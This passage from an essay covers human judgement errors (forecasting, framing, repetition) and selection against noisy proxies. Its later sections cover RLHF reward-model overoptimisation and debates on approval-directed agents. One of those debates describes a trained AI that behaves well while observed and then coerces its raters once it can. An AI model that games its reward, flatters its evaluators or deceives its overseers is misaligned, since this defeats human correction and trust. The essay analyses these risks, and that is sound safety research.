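Even if the misreading explains much of the bias in experiments, it may also cause errors outside them. A patient who wonders whether surgery will make her happier can confuse the same two questions on her own. She may correctly predict that she will be delighted whenever she thinks about her new knee, and take this to mean that she will be delighted most of the time. How people feel when they think about an event can differ greatly from how they feel most of the time. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their feelings before and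 after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. A few months after the attacks, their day-to-day emotions were about the same as before, yet they reported intense sadness, anger and anxiety when asked about the attacks.

### Getting the order right and the size wrong

Someone can misjudge how good each option will feel and still know which will feel better. Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling therefore separated *absolute* accuracy, which is how close a forecast comes to the later feeling, from *relative* accuracy, which is whether higher forecasts go with higher later feelings. If Ann predicts 80 out of 100 and feels 60, while Beth predicts 50 and feels 30, both forecasts are 20 points too high, but they put Ann and Beth in the right order.

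According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, two researchers reanalysed the raw data from published studies of how well people predict their emotions, and reached a less damning conclusion than the original studies had. The data came from 16 studies in 11 articles, with 1,074 participants, according to a summary by TherapyToronto. People did better on relative accuracy than their absolute errors suggested. This kind of relative accuracy would help a clinic decide which patients need counselling most, but it is less directly useful to a single patient, who has to compare her own options.

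In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 adults in Australia to predict each evening for a week how they would feel the next day, then rate their feelings up to nine times during that day. Participants overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points out of 100 and their negative feelings by about 6. They could roughly tell better days from worse ones. When they predicted 10 points more positive feeling than was usual for them, they went on to feel about 3 points more than usual.

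Forecasts for a whole week were less accurate. People predicted negative feelings 16 points higher than the average of their moment-to-moment reports. But at the end of the week they remembered feeling worse than they had reported, and their forecasts were only 8 points higher than those memories. The size of the error therefore depends on whether we compare forecasts with reports made during the week or with later memories of it, and the fuller-information standard doesn't specify which to believe.

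In a second study, 69 people named each morning what they were least looking forward to that day, and reported that evening how it had gone. They slightly overestimated how unpleasant they would feel, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. These were everyday annoyances that people had experienced many times before, so we can't infer from the result how well anyone predicts life after major surgery. But it is evidence against the idea that people are hopeless at forecasting their feelings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that studies have found overestimation, underestimation and accuracy, although about two-thirds of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy.

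Exaggeration does the patient the least harm when it affects all her options equally. Suppose surgery would raise her average happiness by 6 points and physiotherapy by 3, but she expects 18 and 9. She has tripled both figures and still prefers the better treatment. But she could misjudge whether either treatment is worth having, since she might accept twelve painful weeks for a gain of 18 points but not for 6.

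Focalism is unlikely to make people exaggerate every option equally, because some options are much easier to picture than others. Suppose surgery would help a patient by 4 points and physiotherapy by 6. If she imagines surgery vividly and expects four times its true benefit, but expects only one and a half times the true benefit of a dull course of exercises, she will predict 16 points for surgery and 9 for physiotherapy. She will then choose the worse treatment, even though she has no false belief about what either involves.

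### Moral verdicts that depend on wording

Wording can change a judgement even when the facts stay the same. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The certain option was identical in both versions, but 72% chose it when they read about lives saved and only 22% when they read about deaths.

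This is a *framing effect*. The usual explanation is that people who read "saved" start from everyone dying and count survivors as gains, while people who read "die" start from everyone living and count deaths as losses. People tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and take risks to avoid losses. Velleman worried that a fully informed person's desires might depend on how the facts were represented, and here changing a single word changed people's choices.

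An *order effect* occurs when an earlier case changes people's verdict on a later one. Philosophers often discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one case, someone can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, someone can stop it only by pushing a person into its path. People are usually more willing to accept diverting the trolley than pushing someone, but they judge the diversion more harshly if they have just considered the push.

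Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used such results to argue that moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs that people don't infer from other beliefs, need independent confirmation. According to Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, he reasoned that if we form beliefs in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, we aren't justified in holding them without such confirmation. He thought that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, that they occur in many circumstances, and that we ought to know both facts. Unlike the evolutionary argument against realism, his argument doesn't depend on what goodness is. If someone approves of an action under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, we can know that they are wrong at least once without knowing which verdict is correct.

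Demaree-Cotton accepted the first step but objected that the argument must show how likely framing is to change a verdict, not just that it has some effect. She estimated this likelihood from the difference between groups. In one experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies to a woman who is buying his car. When participants read first about strangers and then about friends, 88% thought the lie was worse between friends. In the reverse order, only 66% did. By her reckoning, the verdicts of 22% of participants depended on the order, and the other 78% would have answered the same either way.

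She applied this method to a range of studies and found that, where framing had a detectable effect, an average of 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same. The lowest figure was 60%, from an experiment with only 25 people in each group. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45% chance of being wrong, and most of these results implied a much lower risk. She also expected framing to matter less in ordinary life, because the experiments mostly used strange dilemmas on which people have no firm opinions. Wording would presumably have very little effect on someone's belief that torturing a child is wrong.

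### Why the 80% figure needs care

When two groups see different wordings, the difference in their approval rates can understate how many people the wording affects, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that out of 100 people, a new wording would turn 30 from approval to disapproval and 10 from disapproval to approval. The approval rate would fall by only 20 points, although 40 people would have changed their verdict. So if the difference between groups is 20 points, *at most* 80% of people would have given the same answer under both wordings.

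A verdict that depends on wording is still right some of the time. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the two wordings are equivalent, someone who flips between them is right under one and wrong under the other. If 20% of people flip and both wordings are equally common, framing accounts for wrong verdicts in about 10% of cases. The other 80% of people give the same answer under both wordings, but that answer may still be wrong. For example, a person who thinks that foreigners' deaths don't matter may think so under any wording.

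Demaree-Cotton also considers the effect of several irrelevant factors at once. If three factors each had an independent 20% chance of deciding the verdict, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%. She points out that nobody had tested whether framing effects combine in this way. The studies also did not show whether everyone is somewhat vulnerable or a fifth of people are vulnerable nearly all the time.

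To find out who changes their mind when a dilemma is reframed, researchers have to show the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of *some* moral judgements. But people may answer differently the second time simply because they are unsure, so only changes beyond this ordinary variation count as framing effects. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, therefore examined whether people's judgements about such dilemmas stay the same over time.

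Framing can change how strongly people hold a verdict without reversing it, and Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that we have to consider this strength too. Someone may think a hospital was wrong to move a donor up its waiting list however the case is worded, but object strongly enough to complain under only one wording. Counting reversed verdicts would miss this change.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues measured the average size of the shift in a later and much larger analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021). They combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive wordings with equivalent negative ones. When different people saw each wording, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical answer under one wording lies beyond about 69% of the answers under the other, compared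 with 50% if wording had no effect.

The published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Small studies with weak results were suspiciously rare, and many results only just met the conventional threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers filled in the studies that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.22, or about 59% instead of 69%. This correction is a guess, because small studies can find larger effects for reasons other than selective publication. Also, about 85% of the results in one comparison came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, so the average is much better evidence about choices between rescue programmes than about moral judgement in general.

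McDonald and colleagues criticise Demaree-Cotton's 80% figure because a difference between groups doesn't establish how likely it is that a particular person's verdict depended on the frame. They add that even modest unreliability might be unacceptable when a moral mistake could end a friendship. McDonald, Yin and colleagues made a similar argument in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), replying to Joshua May's claim that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly.

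The evidence supports Sinnott-Armstrong's argument well for unfamiliar dilemmas, but much less well for moral judgement as a whole. Most verdicts probably don't change with the framing in the experiments Demaree-Cotton examined. But someone facing an unfamiliar moral question has good reason to describe it in more than one way before answering, and to look for further support if the answer changes.

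### Whether expertise or reflection helps

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, even though many philosophers teach the trolley problem and ought to be hard to sway. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they tested whether reflection would help, using 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

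On the first disaster problem they read, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky programme when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% did when they were worded in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The philosophers' gap of 47 points means that, on Demaree-Cotton's measure, at most 53% of them would have chosen the same programme under either wording. She might reply that choosing a programme isn't the same as judging it morally, which is why she left the original disease problem out of her survey. Schwitzgebel and Cushman regard the choice as a moral one because other people's lives depend on it.

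The order of the cases also affected participants' judgments. They rated diverting a runaway boxcar on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). On average, they rated it slightly good (3.2) when they saw this case first, but slightly bad (4.2) when they had already read about killing one person by pushing him or dropping him into the boxcar's path.

Participants told to reflect took up to twice as long to answer, but the framing and order of the problems influenced their answers no less. The researchers also did not find smaller effects among philosophers who specialised in ethics, claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them. Some of these subgroups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

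Some psychologists think people who respond to framing may be reasoning correctly. "200 people will be saved" could mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" could mean *at least* 400, so the two wordings may describe different prospects. But when participants read a second problem with the opposite wording, their answers moved towards those people gave under the wording they had seen first. If they had simply been interpreting each sentence this way, the first problem shouldn't have affected their answers to the second.

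People's views on general principles may be more stable than their judgements of particular cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. This effect did not appear in the 2015 study, where 59% accepted the principle after one order and 62% after the other. But philosophers' views on another principle, about harming someone face to face, did vary with the cases they had read.

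Experience may help so little here because it brings no feedback. A philosopher can work on trolley problems for thirty years without finding out that she got one wrong.

### Claims that seem true because they are familiar

People also judge claims by features that have little to do with their content. One is *processing fluency*, which is how easily someone reads, understands or remembers a claim. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out from the background or nearly blended into it. People were somewhat more likely to call a statement true when it was easy to read.

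Repetition has a similar effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher and colleagues asked students to rate how likely trivia statements were to be true, on three occasions two weeks apart. Students gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether or not they were true. In *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 such studies and found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by about half a standard deviation.

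People probably believe repeated claims more because familiar claims are easier to process, and they take the ease as a sign of truth. This is often a sensible habit. If many people with separate sources say that a hospital is clean, a patient will hear it more often than a false claim that one person made up. The habit fails when she hears one rumour ten times, because repetition makes the rumour familiar without adding any evidence. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised the apparent truth even of statements that contradicted what people knew, such as that a sari is the skirt worn by Scots.

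Most research on how repetition makes claims more believable uses trivia, where people have little other information and lose nothing by being wrong. It matters here because judgements of goodness depend on beliefs about facts. If a patient has read "most people walk normally within a month" on three posters, she may think the operation is better than it is, even if nobody put up the posters to persuade her. Familiarity can also affect judgements more directly. Psychologists have found that people often come to like a shape or a face more just from seeing it repeatedly.

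### What people choose and what they later endorse

Economists often take what people choose as evidence of what is good for them. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this for Facebook. Shortly before the 2018 American midterm elections, they asked users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then randomly chose some of the people who would accept less than $102 and paid them $102 to deactivate, while the rest kept their accounts.

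Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent some of it watching television alone and some of it with friends and family. They knew less about the news than the control group, but held less polarised political views. They also reported slightly greater well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Someone who demands $100 to give up a service presumably doesn't expect to feel even slightly better without it.

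After the four weeks, participants were free to use Facebook again. Several weeks later, those who had deactivated reported using the mobile app about 22% less than the control group did. They also asked for less money than the control group to give Facebook up again. Most agreed that the break had been good for them.

By the fuller-information standard, this is some evidence that many users had overvalued Facebook. They had little recent experience of life without it, and they valued it less once they had some. But the change was limited, and most people went back and still wanted a substantial payment to leave again. Some may have used Facebook less because the break weakened a habit, not because they had learned anything. The experiment also left out the people who valued Facebook most, and participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected how they rated their well-being.

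Lower ratings of well-being don't settle whether Facebook was good for its users. Someone who uses it to follow the news or keep in touch with a sick relative might think this worth feeling slightly worse, and needn't be making a mistake by staying. Users more clearly made a mistake if they expected to miss Facebook badly, found that they didn't, and would have left sooner if they had known.

### Random and systematic error

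Errors of the same size can have very different consequences, depending on whether they point in the same direction. *Random* errors are as likely to be too high as too low. *Systematic* errors, or biases, lean one way on average. Suppose many patients each estimate how soon they will be able to drive after surgery. Their estimates are too short by b weeks on average, and they vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of s weeks. If we average n estimates, then

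expected squared error = b² + s²/n.

If b is 4 and s is 6, a single estimate has an expected squared error of 16 + 36 = 52, so the typical error is about 7 weeks. Averaging 100 estimates shrinks the random part from 36 to 0.36 but leaves the systematic part at 16. The typical error is then about 4 weeks, and asking more patients will never bring it below 4.

Once someone has measured a systematic error, it is easier to correct than a random one. A surgeon who knows that patients underestimate the wait before they can drive by four weeks can tell them to add four weeks, whereas she can't predict the direction of a particular patient's random error. But a clinic that wants more bookings can use the same knowledge without lying, by asking patients for their own estimates and leaving them uncorrected.

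The effects of framing partly cancel when the wording varies, but not when someone uses one wording throughout to get a particular result. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 68% of philosophers preferred the safe rescue programme when the options were described in terms of lives saved, and 21% preferred it when they were described in terms of deaths. If public notices used each wording half the time, support for the safe programme would be about 45%. An official who wants that programme to win can write every notice in terms of lives saved and expect about 68%.

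## Why choosing whatever looks best makes appearances less reliable

The official who writes every notice in terms of lives saved controls what people read but doesn't make them worse at judging. Anyone who picks the options a person will judge, or makes those options look better, can similarly affect how often that person is right.

### The same judge with different options

Suppose the knee patient approves of 90% of good treatments and 10% of bad ones. If her hospital has screened the treatments she hears about, perhaps 80% of them are good. Out of 1,000 treatments, she would approve of 720 of the 800 good ones and 20 of the 200 bad ones, so about 97% of the treatments she approves of would be good.

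Now suppose she reads brochures from private clinics, and only 10% of their treatments are good. Out of 1,000 treatments, she approves of 90 of the 100 good ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones, so only half of the treatments she approves of are good.

The clinics can also learn what makes her say yes. They hire better photographers and quote their happiest patients, until 60% of the bad treatments pass. She then approves 540 bad treatments along with the 90 good ones, so only 14% of the treatments she approves are good.

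| Where 1,000 treatments come from | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | Share of approved that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, 80% good | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| Clinics, 10% good | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Clinics, 10% good, bad ones polished | 90 | 540 | 14% |

If q is the share of options that are good, a the share of good ones she approves and b the share of bad ones she approves, then

predictive value = aq / (aq + b(1 − q)).

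Polishing the brochures makes her approval weaker evidence that a treatment is good. She used to be nine times as likely to approve of a good treatment as a bad one, and now she is only one and a half times as likely. The good clinics can't fix this by polishing their own brochures, because even if she approved of all 100 good treatments, only 16% of the treatments she approved of would be good.

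A second opinion also helps less when the brochures are polished. Suppose a friend judges as well as the patient does and makes independent mistakes, and the patient accepts only treatments they both approve. The share of accepted treatments that are good then rises from 50% to 90% with plain brochures, but only from 14% to 20% with polished ones. The second increase is probably even smaller in practice, because the same photographs are likely to fool them both.

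### The best-looking of a hundred

People often compare options and take the best instead of approving or rejecting each one. Suppose the patient scores 100 treatments and chooses the one with the highest score. Let V be a treatment's actual value, E her error about it, and S how good it looks to her:

S = V + E.

Assume V and E are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her errors are then purely random, so her scores are right on average across all the treatments.

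They are not right on average for the treatment she chooses. V and E have the same distribution, so nothing in the model distinguishes one from the other. If all we know is their total, we should expect them to be equal. They add up to S, so each must be half of it:

expected V, given S = S/2.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking treatment scores about 3.5 but is worth about 1.8.

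| Treatments compared | Average score of the best-looking | Average actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

If she could see the actual values of the 100 treatments, she would choose one worth 2.5. Choosing by appearance gets her about 70% of that gain. But the chosen treatment is only half as good as it looks, because a treatment seldom looks better than 99 others unless she has overrated it. The gap between appearance and actual value widens as she compares more treatments.

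*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a more general version of this result. When the averages are zero, the expected value is S times the variance of V divided by the combined variance of V and E. If the patient judged more carelessly, so that her errors had a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of 100 treatments would score higher, at about 5.6, but be worth less, at about 1.1.

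A patient who knows how large her errors tend to be can discount what she sees, but she may not realise that she needs to. A treatment she comes across by chance is, on average, as good as it looks. If a website scores 100 treatments and shows her only the one with the highest score, she still sees just one treatment, but its score is about twice its true value.

### When one large error wins

She can rely on halving the score only because very large errors are so rare on a bell curve. In this model, the most likely way for a treatment to score 6 is to have a value of 3 and an error of 3. This combination is about 8,000 times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 6.

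Some errors follow a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, most clinics may exaggerate a little, while one claims to regrow cartilage in a week. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² when x is large. Among 100 treatments, about one has an error above 10, and among 10,000, about one has an error above 100. But only about one treatment in 30,000 has an actual value above 4. A patient who searches long enough will therefore choose the treatment with the most exaggerated claims, and on average it will be about as good as one picked at random.

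*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for errors that are independent of value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors, then as the patient insists on higher and higher scores, the average value of the treatments that reach them returns to the average for all treatments, and the whole gain from selection disappears. If the errors are light-tailed enough and value has no upper limit, the average value keeps rising as she raises her standard.

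Both results depend on errors being independent of value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which scores are right on average at every level of value, but only options of middling value have errors. For example, the best clinics might be too busy to advertise, and the worst might not be able to afford it. The highest scores then go to middling clinics, and the patient can't do much better than average no matter how long she searches.

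These failures are examples of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote, about monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ..." (quoted in Lambert, *Over Optimization*). The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

When people select hard for a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want, they also select for whatever makes the proxy differ from what they want. With bell-shaped errors, this wastes part of their effort, but a high score still indicates a better treatment, so the popular version is too strong for that case. With heavy-tailed errors, selecting hard can waste nearly all of their effort. And if the people supplying the options can raise the score directly, as the clinics did, most of the options that pass may be bad.

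### Searching against a model of human ratings

Like the patient, developers of AI systems choose whatever looks best, but on a much larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the AI system to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

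Gao and colleagues tested what happens when this goes too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. In one experiment, they generated up to 60,000 answers to a question and took the one that a smaller model scored highest, much as the patient chose the best-looking treatment.

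The true score rose at first and then fell as the search widened. A simple formula fitted it well:

true score = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the ones the system usually gives. It is about 1.9 for the best of 100 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks when d reaches α/(2β), and if d passes α/β, the chosen answer is worse on average than one picked at random. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful under stronger selection.

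Independent, bell-shaped errors can't explain the decline, because in that model a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models inaccurately score answers unlike those they were trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training examples, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A wide search will then find answers so long that the extra length doesn't improve them. Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. They therefore thought the decline probably occurs because answers with large errors also tend to be bad, which is compatible with Gao and colleagues' explanation.

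Those early curves came from models of the GPT-3 generation. Rafailov and colleagues later showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the same problem affects methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results well.

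*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. The researchers trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the best result each could achieve when choosing among up to 8,192 answers. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This rule fitted much better than growth in proportion to the data, although for the smallest reward model the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Under the square-root rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 40%. The researchers compare the task to choosing among draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, which is close to the patient's position. If developers search much harder than their data can support, they gain nothing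 further and may lose their earlier gains.

Developers can reduce the damage. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting new ratings during training would recover some of the loss, because people would then judge the unusual answers that the search found. New ratings wouldn't remove the overstatement caused by random error. Lambert lists other remedies, such as combining several reward models, but thinks RLHF can never fully solve the problem because the reward is always a learned approximation.

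None of these experiments measured the gap between what people approve and what is good, because each treated one model's verdicts as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that people may also choose answers that only appear to match what they want, citing a robotic hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it was grasping a ball. The curves therefore measure how quickly selection exploits an imperfect copy of a judge, not how quickly it exploits the judge itself.

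### What users click on and what they say they want

Social media companies use a different proxy, selecting posts that people are likely to react to. In early 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it, linger on it or engage with it in several other ways. Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site than showing them the newest tweets first did.

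In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's algorithm also showed people what they said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

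Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more than recent tweets from accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and reading them left users feeling worse about people on the other side of politics. The comparison partly accounted for users' own tastes, because they had chosen which accounts to follow.

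Engagement was therefore only weakly related to what users said they wanted, and selecting for it made the political tweets worse, according to the users themselves. Angry political posts probably attract replies from people who would rather not have seen them. A company that measured only engagement would have counted those replies as a success.

Ranking by stated preferences had its own side effect. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's feed to put the tweets the user said they wanted at the top. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. They showed less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. A user with fuller information might want to hear more from the other side than she says she does.

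The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to re-rank, so a platform with thousands might avoid this. Their participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and the study compared feeds at a single point in time. It is good evidence that users' clicks differ from their stated wishes, but it can't show which is closer to what they would want on reflection.

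### An agent that does what people would most approve of

In *Approval directed agents*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes an AI system that chooses actions by how much a person would approve of them. He imagines an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. This may seem reckless if approval is only a proxy for goodness.

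Hugh seldom has to rate anything, so Arthur can estimate what Hugh would say after hours of thought, with assistants and the benefit of hindsight, which brings the rating closer to a fully informed verdict. Christiano accepts that an action has to look good to both Hugh and Arthur, so Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker judge would allow. But he thinks Arthur's mistakes would be mild. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly too, but he wouldn't pursue a mistaken goal with great determination.

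The rating scale matters as well, because simple approval, like the patient's yes or no, doesn't reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur will drive across, because that is probably the best action. Christiano says Hugh should give a terrible rating to driving onto an unsafe bridge, and rate being too cautious only slightly below the best action.

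Christiano's *In defense of maximization* discusses the worry that approval and good consequences seem especially likely to diverge in extreme cases. The action that Hugh, the human evaluator, rates highest might be one he misunderstands. The most persuasive argument might be one that exploits his weaknesses rather than an honest one. In an extreme case, merely looking at a proposal might compromise the computer that records his approval.

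Christiano makes four replies. Hugh rates actions rather than whole outcomes, so Arthur has fewer ways to meet a goal as stated while defeating its purpose. Other AI systems of similar ability can help Hugh find objections. Slightly weaker systems can look for flaws in the rating process before anyone relies on it. Finally, Arthur's internal steps can be ones Hugh would approve of, in which case Arthur wouldn't search for ways to fool him.

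Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give the first reply some support in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They argue that, under natural conditions, virtually any objective that judges an agent by outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. But Christiano also wants Hugh to rate actions more highly when Hugh expects them to have better consequences. Hugh can still be wrong about those consequences, as the patient can about an operation. So rating actions removes some dangers, but Arthur may still find the actions Hugh most overrates.

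The fourth reply would address that possibility directly, but it is the least certain. Christiano says the biggest question is whether approval can plausibly guide an AI system's internal behaviour. He doesn't think the remaining concern is fatal, though he would feel more comfortable with systems that don't "apply their ingenuity" to exploiting their users.

### Small errors everywhere or a large error somewhere

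Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. He argues that people make systematic errors when they rate things, and that an AI system that perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them. In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one speaker asks why slightly inaccurate ratings should be so dangerous. The other replies that they aren't if every rating is only slightly off, but that ratings may be roughly right for most options and wildly wrong for a few.

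If an option's apparent value is never more than ε away from its actual value, the judge's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best option. In the worst case, she overrates the option she chooses by ε and underrates the best one by ε. This limit holds however many options she compares. Bell-shaped errors have no such bound. They are small for most treatments, but when the patient chooses the best-looking of 10,000 treatments, she has overrated it by 2.7 on average.

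The questioner offers a counterexample, but it seems to fit the other speaker's view. At 20 he tried to read more pages each day, and soon switched to lighter books that were faster to read. He thinks the page count was just a rough approximation that failed in an ordinary way. But it was probably a reasonable guide while he was choosing among serious books, and a poor one for light books, which he had less reason to choose before he started counting.

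As an example of people's ratings being badly wrong, the second speaker cites the gap between felt and remembered happiness. Someone might spend 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in line, but the lines take up only 30% of the memory. He doesn't claim that such mistakes would be lethal on their own. To conclude that, he must also assume that training on ratings would produce a powerful system that aims at the ratings themselves, which might force its raters to press the thumbs-up button.

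The questioner objects that training would penalise any such behaviour. The reply is that a system with an accurate model of its training would behave well in simulations, because real people outside would mark it down for behaving badly, and would stop behaving well once it could control those people. The questioner thinks this is a good guess about very capable systems but suspects reality will be stranger. Both agree that this particular problem would roughly disappear if raters knew everything. So the disagreement about catastrophe is mainly about what a system learns to aim at, which evidence about human error can't settle.

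One reader of the dialogue objected that the equation S = V + E assumes every appearance contains the actual value plus some error, whereas a bad proxy might match what people want in familiar cases and be almost unrelated to it in strange ones. A defender of the equation replied that it is a natural starting point because training usually makes the proxy and what people want agree, since both depend on some of the same features. He conceded that independence is a very strong assumption.

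### Stopping the search early

If appearances are least trustworthy at the extremes, we might do better to avoid options that look extremely good. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI system designing a *siren world*, a possible future that looks wonderful to anyone who inspects it but is terrible in ways they don't see. Even if no AI system designs one, an unrestricted search through possible futures might pick a siren world if any are possible, whatever criteria people use. Armstrong therefore recommends constrained or imperfect searches, which he thinks are safer.

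Critics pointed out that a lower standard doesn't make a future any better in the respects people forgot to check. People have to identify those respects before they can improve them. Armstrong's defenders can reply that if acceptable futures are rare and siren worlds are much rarer, someone who stops at the first acceptable future will probably never encounter a siren world.

Whether stopping early is wise depends on how extreme the worst errors are. In the bell-curve model, a patient who compares 10 treatments instead of 100 gives up about 0.7 units of actual value and gains no safety. But if one brochure in 1,000 is a very convincing fraud, she has about a 1% chance of encountering one when she compares 10 treatments and a 63% chance when she compares 1,000. She usually knows how many treatments she has compared, but not how extreme the worst errors are.

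### Plans that are honest, approved and bad

This can happen without anyone lying. Some AI safety researchers argue that a plan can be bad even if an AI system describes it truthfully and people approve it after giving detailed feedback. True statements can be very persuasive when presented in a well-chosen order. If developers try thousands of systems and keep the ones whose plans win approval, they may select for flattering plans even though no system intended to flatter anyone.

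King Midas, the familiar example, got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, but he hadn't considered that this would include his food. A modern planner would foresee that problem, but might overlook a less obvious one or be too invested in the plan to look for problems. A plan can also go wrong by leaving decisions for later. People may approve of "learn more, then decide what to do next" without noticing that the procedure for deciding would lead to an outcome they would now reject.

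By the fuller-information standard, a plan can be bad even if everyone honestly approved it. Supporters of this argument also cite other evidence of what people value, such as how they behave, what they enjoy and what they will approve of later. Choosing plans for the approval they get today can make that approval a less reliable guide to all of these.

Asking the honest system which of its plans people would later regret could help a great deal, just as one warning would have been enough for Midas. But every true answer leaves something out, and the system has to judge which omissions matter. Doing that well requires knowing what people would care about if they had thought of it, which is what their approval was supposed to show.

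## Persuasive answers that are wrong or harmful

Training an AI system to win people's approval can make its answers better or just more convincing, much as a clinic can attract patients with better treatments or better brochures. Developers may not be able to tell from the ratings they collect whether the answers have actually improved.

### What training on approval rewards

RLHF trains a system on scores from a reward model, which developers have fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. If r is an answer's score, a common way of fitting the model assumes that

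P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer that scores one point higher than the other should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%. An answer's truth affects training only through the people who rate it. If they can't spot an error, their ratings won't train the reward model to penalise it.

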